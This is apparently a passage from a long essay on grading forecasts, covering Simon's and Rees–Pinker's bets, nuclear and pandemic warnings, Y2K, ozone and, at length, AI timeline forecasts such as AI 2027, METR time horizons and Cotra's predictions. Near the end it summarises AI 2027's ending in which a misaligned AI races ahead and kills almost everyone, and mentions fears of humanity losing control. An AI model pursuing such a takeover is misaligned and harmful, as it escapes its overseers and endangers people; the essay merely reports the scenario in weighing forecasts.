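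*Truth Serum* reports that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all. Simon expected human welfare to improve, and he complained that the new bets measured only the surrounding conditions. He compared this to predicting better performances at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the state of the track. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his original bet, because the price of tungsten is a very indirect measure of how well people live.

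### Three forecasts of nuclear attack

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, told a meeting of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests. In 1966 two American hydrogen bombs fell near Palomares in Spain and their conventional explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, but Snow was plainly warning of something worse.

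People who quote Snow's "certainty" tend to leave out its conditions, which were that countries reached no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and more states joined it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, but the arms race continued, and China tested a bomb in 1964, within the six years Snow had allowed. Because the conditions were only partly met, a grader could reasonably call the forecast either wrong or void. Snow should not have claimed certainty in any case. He reasoned that enough weapons in enough hands must eventually lead to an accident or an act of madness, which is a reason to expect the risk to grow but not to expect a disaster by a particular date.

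Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not. The following year, US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years was 20%, and their average was 29%. No nuclear attack happened in either period.

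The decade without a nuclear attack counts more heavily against Allison than against the median specialist. Allison thought a nuclear attack on one country by one kind of attacker was "more likely than not", while the median specialist gave a 20% chance to a nuclear attack on any country by anyone. Suppose a third forecaster had given each event a 2% chance. If we read Allison's phrase as 51%, the lack of an attack favours the third forecaster over Allison by two to one (0.98/0.49), but over the median specialist by only about 1.2 to one (0.98/0.80).

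Allison can reply that the path changed, because the United States and other governments removed weapons-grade uranium from many poorly guarded sites during those years. But to say that the removals prevented an attack, we would need evidence that terrorists would otherwise have obtained the uranium and built a bomb.

The Lugar survey also asked about a major chemical attack, and one took place within the ten years it covered. In August 2013, sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, so it is inaccurate to cite the survey as a list of fears that never came true.

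### *The Limits to Growth* and its later checks

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, included a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gave 9 years for gold and 20 for petroleum, or 29 and 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times larger. The book often appears on lists of failed prophecies because the shorter figures are taken as predictions that gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992.

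The book's main forecast covered a much longer period. If population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued on their existing trends, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. The most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry.

Researchers can check part of the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* before the date of the predicted collapse, because the book's computer model produced a curve for each quantity over time. In 2008 the Australian scientist Graham Turner compared three decades of data with the model's scenarios. The data were closest to the "standard run", in which nobody changes course and a collapse follows this century. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and four scenarios. Of the two that fitted best, one assumes twice the natural resources of the standard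 run and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

The scenarios in Herrington's study had barely separated by 2020, so a good fit up to that point can't show which one the world is following. Some news reports nonetheless treated the study as confirmation that society was heading for collapse. Herrington also used a version of the model that its makers had updated in the 2000s, when they already knew what had happened in the earlier decades. The downturn is the surprising part of the forecast, and it hasn't been tested yet. In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within a decade or so of 2021, so the 2030s should be a much better test than the previous fifty years.

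### The bet on a biological disaster

In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted a $400 bet offered by the astronomer Martin Rees on the website Long Bets. Rees had predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. Long Bets sets even odds on every bet and allows no partial wins.

The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, quotes Rees's argument that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe. Rees defined "bioerror" as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. He had been writing about the danger since 2002. According to an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*, some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

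COVID-19 easily met the bet's numerical terms. Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. If the bet had been about any pandemic, Rees would have won that year. But a bioerror requires a human mistake, so the result depended on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to people from an animal.

In June 2021, before the bet was settled, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared that Rees had clearly won because of the death toll. UnHerd pointed out at about the same time that the bet depended on the origin of the virus. Rees and Pinker's joint essay that month, *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021), discussed whether to name a winner.

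Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that he and Rees had not written rigorous criteria because neither had expected the cause to be so unclear. They quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would mean a win for Rees, and that the early consensus for an animal origin wasn't convincing enough to settle the bet. They eventually borrowed a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

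Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim ...* (2020) resolved "No", so Pinker won his bet with Rees under the terms they had agreed. But a few weeks before the deadline, Pinker had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not, so both men believed that Rees's forecast had probably come true.

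The rule depended on what health agencies were willing to announce. Before the deadline, Ridley checked the listed agencies and found that most had expressed no view, that China's agency was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and that Public Health England no longer existed. An agency that had never examined the question counted the same as one that had found good evidence for an animal origin, so "No" was very likely whatever had happened in Wuhan.

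Other resolution rules would have given different results. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support a ...* (2021) also resolved "No", but its *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated ...* (2021) resolved "Ambiguous". The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin of the virus.

| Possible rule for settling the bet | Result |
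|---|---|
| Two of eleven public health agencies favour a laboratory origin by the end of 2024 (the agreed rule) | Pinker wins |
| Most US intelligence organisations favour a laboratory origin by the end of 2024 | Pinker wins |
| Any US federal body concludes before June 2022 that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, Wuhan's province | Unclear |
| The White House's position in 2025 | Rees wins |
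| Whichever origin Pinker himself thought likelier in December 2024 | Rees wins |

In January 2025, weeks after the bet's deadline, the CIA judged that COVID-19 more likely had a laboratory origin. The agency had reanalysed existing intelligence, with no new evidence, and still considered both origins plausible (Fortune, 2025). An earlier announcement would not have changed the bet's outcome, because the CIA isn't a public health agency. According to an intelligence memo from the same month, quoted in *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026), the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related accident, though with low confidence, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured an animal origin.

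The scientific question of where the coronavirus came from remains open in late 2026. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026) notes that the White House page restates a congressional report and offers no new scientific study. It also describes genetic research that points to at least two separate jumps from animals to people. It cites a US intelligence report that found no direct evidence that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the virus before the pandemic.

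Rees could have avoided much of this trouble by separately forecasting the chance that a pandemic would kill a million people by the end of 2020 and the chance that human error would be the cause if one did. Events would have settled the first forecast in 2020, even if nobody could ever settle the second.

### Warnings of a coronavirus pandemic

Whatever the origin of COVID-19, researchers had warned of a pandemic like it. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong reviewed research on SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus that killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003. They described the large reservoir of similar viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the habit of eating exotic mammals in southern China, as a "time bomb". In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned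 that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. Policymakers and analysts had nonetheless considered a devastating pandemic very unlikely, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published during the COVID-19 pandemic.

These warnings deserve credit, but they gave no deadline or probability, so nobody can score them as they could score the Lugar survey. The right warning is also easy to pick out afterwards. The World Health Organization's 2018 list of priority diseases included SARS, Ebola, Lassa fever, Zika and several others, and a warning about any of them would now look prescient if that disease had spread around the world instead.

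The dispute over the virus's origin further limits the credit these forecasts deserve. Cheng's group had warned about contact with animals, and Rees and others had warned about laboratory accidents, so one of the warnings will match the cause, whichever it was. Either way, Cheng's group was right that coronaviruses like SARS remained a serious threat to people.

### Prevented disasters and false alarms

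A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster. Such a forecast is called self-defeating, and anyone who looks only at the outcome will mistake it for a false alarm. Once people have taken precautions, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, so a grader needs other evidence. Suppose precautions against a real danger work nine times in ten. The chance of no disaster is then 90% if the danger was real and 100% if it was imaginary, which favours "false alarm" by only about 1.1 to one.

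Strong evidence supports the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Part of the damage appeared before governments had done much to prevent it. In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica every spring, which models had failed to predict. Two years later, measurements from research aircraft showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, which forms when CFCs break down, was highest.

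Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and later tightened the limits. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked and then declined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. That outcome can't be observed, but scientists have measured both the chemical process that destroys ozone and the early damage.

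Forecasts of disaster from the year 2000 computer bug are harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date changed. Engineers had found many real faults, and some of those they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome.

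Countries that had prepared much less for the Y2K bug, including Italy and Russia, had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. That may explain part of the result, but it does little to justify the economist Edward Yardeni's forecast of a 70% chance that the bug would cause a global recession. If the danger had been that great, the least prepared countries should have had conspicuous trouble.

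| Evidence | Ozone loss | Year 2000 bug | Nuclear terrorism, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some of the harm occur anyway? | Yes, over Antarctica | Yes, on a small scale | No |
| Did anyone confirm how it would happen? | Yes, with measurements from aircraft | Yes, in faulty programs | Partly, since some uranium was poorly guarded |
| Did places with fewer precautions suffer more? | No comparison, because countries share the atmosphere | Not noticeably | No clear comparison |
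| Most likely verdict | Prevented disaster | Real fault, exaggerated danger | Unknown |

Adding "unless we act" to a forecast after its deadline has passed changes the forecast. Allison, however, said from the start that nuclear terrorism was preventable, so he can at least argue that prevention worked.

### How much a miss counts

A single miss is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast, but repeated misses are stronger evidence. If forecasters give a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated disasters, there is an 11% chance that none will happen (0.8^10). With twenty such disasters, the chance falls to about 1%, so twenty misses would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high. The specialists in the Lugar survey were all forecasting the same event, so their answers don't count as 85 separate misses.

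Ehrlich's famine forecast is different because he stated it as a certainty, so a single miss refuted it. It would be unfair to calculate a success rate for catastrophe forecasters in general from his forecast, Snow's and Allison's. All three are well known partly because the disasters didn't happen, so they are a biased sample, as a list of failed prophecies would be.

Humanity has survived every past catastrophe, including those that people correctly predicted. Correctly predicting a pandemic doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of extinction. Ehrlich was wrong about famine in the 1970s, but that is only weak evidence against someone else's forecast of extinction from a different cause.

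## Grading AI timelines against actual progress

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The forecast had a deadline and a fairly clear meaning, and by 1985 it had plainly failed. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed resembled the newer ones.

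That record is a good reason to ignore an unsupported claim that AGI is twenty years away. It is weaker evidence against a forecast that extrapolates from measurements, which Simon didn't have. People who must act before the forecast date can't wait until then to grade the forecast, but grading can start much sooner if the forecaster also describes the steps along the way.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the best-known AI timeline forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do all of its coding, take over its research and become superintelligent during 2027. One co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, considered 2027 the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and other authors' medians ran into the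 early 2030s. The co-author suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that progress had about an 80% chance of being slower. The authors therefore expected actual progress to be graded as somewhat slower than the scenario.

### Turning predictions into a pace

To grade the scenario, its authors estimate how fast the world is moving through it. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in April, reached that value in October, after about six months. In its simplest form the calculation is:

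pace = months the scenario took / months the world took = 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applied this approach in February 2026 to 15 numerical predictions, with very uneven results.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
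| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |

SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the authors made their prediction. They expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

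With all 15 predictions weighted equally, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. The authors instead combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories. That gave between 58% and 66%, and they chose about 65% as the headline figure. They grouped the predictions this way because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. They are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much there will be, so they didn't want it to make up almost half of the grade. If those seven predictions had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

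The choice of average changes the resulting date. The scenario's "takeoff", from full automation of coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months before takeoff would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (average of categories) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% (mean of all predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
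| 84% (median of all predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors first gave a range of late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the first row. They then moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. All of these dates assume that the pace of progress won't change much for other reasons, though the scenario is about AI speeding up AI research.

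The multiplier for AI time horizons depends on which version of the forecast counts as the prediction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a person three hours. The AI Futures Project published a graph of how time horizons would grow, but the curve contained an error. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the project's model should have produced, and at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The higher figure is a fair test of the model, but readers saw the published curve, so the lower figure is a fair test of the forecast. If this counts as one of the 15 predictions, the choice of figure changes the simple mean by less than three percentage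 points, so it matters much more to anyone who cites the time horizon on its own.

### Who does the grading

Like Kurzweil, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it published its spreadsheet, admitted its misses and chose the average that gave it a lower mark. It graded its descriptive predictions more loosely, judging most of them to be on pace without giving a count. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors doubted that people used agents this way especially often, but considered the spirit of the prediction correct. They also included a passage about companies training models to follow a written specification, while admitting that this was already true when they wrote it. They were stricter about the race between companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months,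 but they put the real leader no more than two months ahead.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The update dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the scenario had missed badly, and this may explain some of the increase. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it also removes poor results from the record. A second August figure that kept the old predictions would have shown how much of the rise was real.

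The forecast with the largest error in the August grading was how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The AI Futures Project wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, but it kept the bad mark. The scenario also had China merging its AI companies' efforts into one national project by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project conceded that this had probably not happened.

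A volunteer with no connection to the authors tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions, and in 2026 listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only "emerging", and 9 were not yet testable. The tracker's headline figure is that 27 of 53, or 51%, are on schedule or better. Excluding the emerging and untestable predictions, it would be 27 of 31, or 87%. The volunteer uses the authors' grading as a reference point where possible, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. The tracker also shows that security predictions were coming true early while benchmark scores were late, a difference that doesn't show up in the pace multipliers. An Anthropic model, for example, was finding thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI did.

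The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projection. Revenue is relevant to AI's economic value, but the boost to research matters more to the forecast because it drives the scenario's rapid AI progress in 2027.

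### A year of revised dates

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland revised their dates repeatedly during 2026. The table uses two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

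| When published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in the 2026 revisions. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. A good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, since anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move to it now. A long series of revisions in the same direction is therefore more worrying than a reversal.

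The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change is based on measurements, but the second is a personal judgement that later measurements can't easily confirm.

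In August the authors also clarified that all their dates would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some had previously allowed for a possible government slowdown and others hadn't, so an August date and an earlier one may rest on different assumptions.

The November revision was the largest and came mainly from a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given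 this less than a 4% chance in August.

A result that a model gave a probability under 4% is strong evidence against the model, provided the result is right. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.24. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the published report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Lifland and colleagues described their analysis of why the model had failed as highly preliminary.

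Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that AI companies' own statements should have changed people's minds months before the METR report. The writer Ramez Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies, he argues that real research tasks are much messier than test tasks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Both findings may be true, since research can speed up even if AI still needs help with long tasks, but they point to different dates for AI replacing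 researchers.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions that are easier to score because each task came with a probability and a deadline. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and another she thought had about a 20% chance. She assessed the predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

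| Area | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
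| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The totals are also consistent with her forecast being almost exactly right. Her probabilities imply that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (four from the first group and one from the second). By 13 August, 60% of the period had passed, so steady progress would have produced three successes. She counted three, or four if the mathematics paper qualifies. The paper is hard to judge because AI had found important new proofs, but several people doubted it could explain them well enough to write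 the paper by itself.

Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring. For the birthday party, one model's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that it hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second answer but recorded the result as unclear. She also warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

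Cotra's forecast for software was clearly too low. In January, the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, would have taken it to just under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

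The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do so many of METR's hardest tasks. Of the 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build tasks difficult enough to measure the year-end figure. If they can't, nobody will be able to score her forecast precisely, even if everyone agrees it was too low.

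### Panel forecasts that events overtook

The expert panel described earlier, LEAP, also underestimated AI's progress on software tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The best so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

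The same survey asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 is about 1.4 doublings, which would take under six months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. Even at eight months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in spring 2027. METR's latest measurements may not clearly settle the question. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

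LEAP's mathematics question shows how much depends on the settlement rule. In 2025 panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A consistent forecaster can't give a higher chance for 2027 than for 2030.

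On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company's AI agents found a spiralling vortex for which the equations break down, and checked the proof by computer. In November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. AI had now solved two of the problems, though most panelists had thought it probably wouldn't solve even one before 2030.

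Yet the 2027 question may still resolve "No". Murphy and colleagues wrote that it resolves "No" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute awards a prize only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he had read these rules. He put the chance at only 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. For 2030 he put it at 40%, twice the panel's median.

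LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution, though, not a prize. MathWorld notes that on 11 September the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, while still listing it as active. If that counts as a credible report, the answer for 2027 is "Yes" and Mayland's Brier score is 0.96, close to the worst possible. If the question requires the institute's formal acceptance, the answer is "No" and his score is 0.0004, close to perfect. Neither score would be much evidence of his view of AI's mathematical ability. Under the stricter reading, even the 2030 question could still resolve "No" for a correct solution, because the institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

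Mayland's higher figure for 2030 came largely from a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company solved one about two months after that. Mayland was surprised that other panelists hadn't given the remark more weight. This is a single success, chosen after the event, so it doesn't show that AI executives' forecasts are generally reliable.

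Metaculus (2024) has a stricter question, which requires an AI to solve a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Even if an AI solved a problem nine years before that date, the question would stay open during peer review.

### When the inputs are wrong

Forecasters often calculate a date from other quantities, and graders can check those quantities long before the date arrives. Cotra's best-known forecast, for example, is a report she drafted in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She called its starting points "biological anchors". For instance, if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs roughly 10^24 in thirty years of growing up, so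 training an AI might take a similar number. Another anchor, based on all the computation evolution took to produce the brain, came to about 10^41. Cotra weighted several anchors, then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would allow developers to meet it. Her median date was about 2050.

Cotra was fairly accurate about spending. She expected a training run costing about $1 billion by 2025, and outside estimates for the largest runs that year are in the hundreds of millions. Her main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Her 2020 forecast relied on the assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, a halving every two and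 a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 4, and a halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Neither that date nor her 2020 one can be graded yet.

Even the figures that forecasters use as data may be wrong. AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but it couldn't rule one out.

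A wrong estimate of the computation used for a model would distort predictions as well as the record. If a new model is as good as its predecessor would have been with 24 times the computation, and outsiders believe the company used eight times as much, they will credit better algorithms with a factor of 3. If the company used only twice as much, the algorithms contributed a factor of 12. A forecaster who relies on the outsiders' estimate, and expects progress to slow when money or electricity runs short, will expect too large a slowdown. The AI Futures Project made an adjustment of this sort in February, when it moved the end of the takeoff from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

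The method that the project came to prefer in August has a similar weakness. It starts from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. If engineers now work s times as fast as they would without AI, the simple version assumes that s − 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate until s reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling every five months and a target of 20, so the number of months t comes from:

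(2 − 1) × 2^(t/5) = 20 − 1

t = 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. But a METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate the speedup, had reported an average of 4. Using these speedups while keeping the other two numbers fixed gives very different dates.

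| Speedup in August 2026 | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

The project took comfort from the fact that forecasts from coding speedup, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The authors chose the inputs for all three, however, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. (Objections to the equations themselves are a separate matter.)

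Time horizons also need careful interpretation, because the same proportional increase can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

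This makes the recent progress look more impressive. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the best 50% time horizon took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes to 40, mostly through the easy stretch, and then only 14 months to rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours. Even if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, the horizon rose 7.5-fold through a harder stretch in those 14 months, compared with tenfold in the previous 21.

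### Why capabilities don't confirm extinction

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and brings its AI under control, and people survive, though a small group holds most of the power. The endings share a story until late 2027. Every prediction graded so far comes from that shared part, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for one ending over the other.

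Rapid progress makes extinction more likely by making AI less likely to stall. Suppose two people each think there is a 60% chance that AI stalls. One divides the remaining 40% equally between survival and extinction, and the other gives 39% to survival and 1% to extinction. If progress rules out a stall, the first person's probability of extinction rises from 20% to 50%, and the second's rises from 1% to 2.5%. Both estimates grow by a factor of 2.5, so the first is still 20 times the second. The progress gives the two people no reason to agree about what happens once AI is powerful.

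In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists several dates that people confuse when they talk about timelines: when an AI gains some ability, when humans can no longer change course, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. In November Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Lifland gave no probability, so he won't have been wrong to worry just because people are clearly still in control in November 2027.

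Cotra makes a similar distinction in her own forecasts. In August she declined to raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones just because AI had reached the easier ones early. She still thought it possible that AI would begin rapidly improving itself before the end of 2026.

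## Whether accuracy on short questions shows whom to trust on extinction

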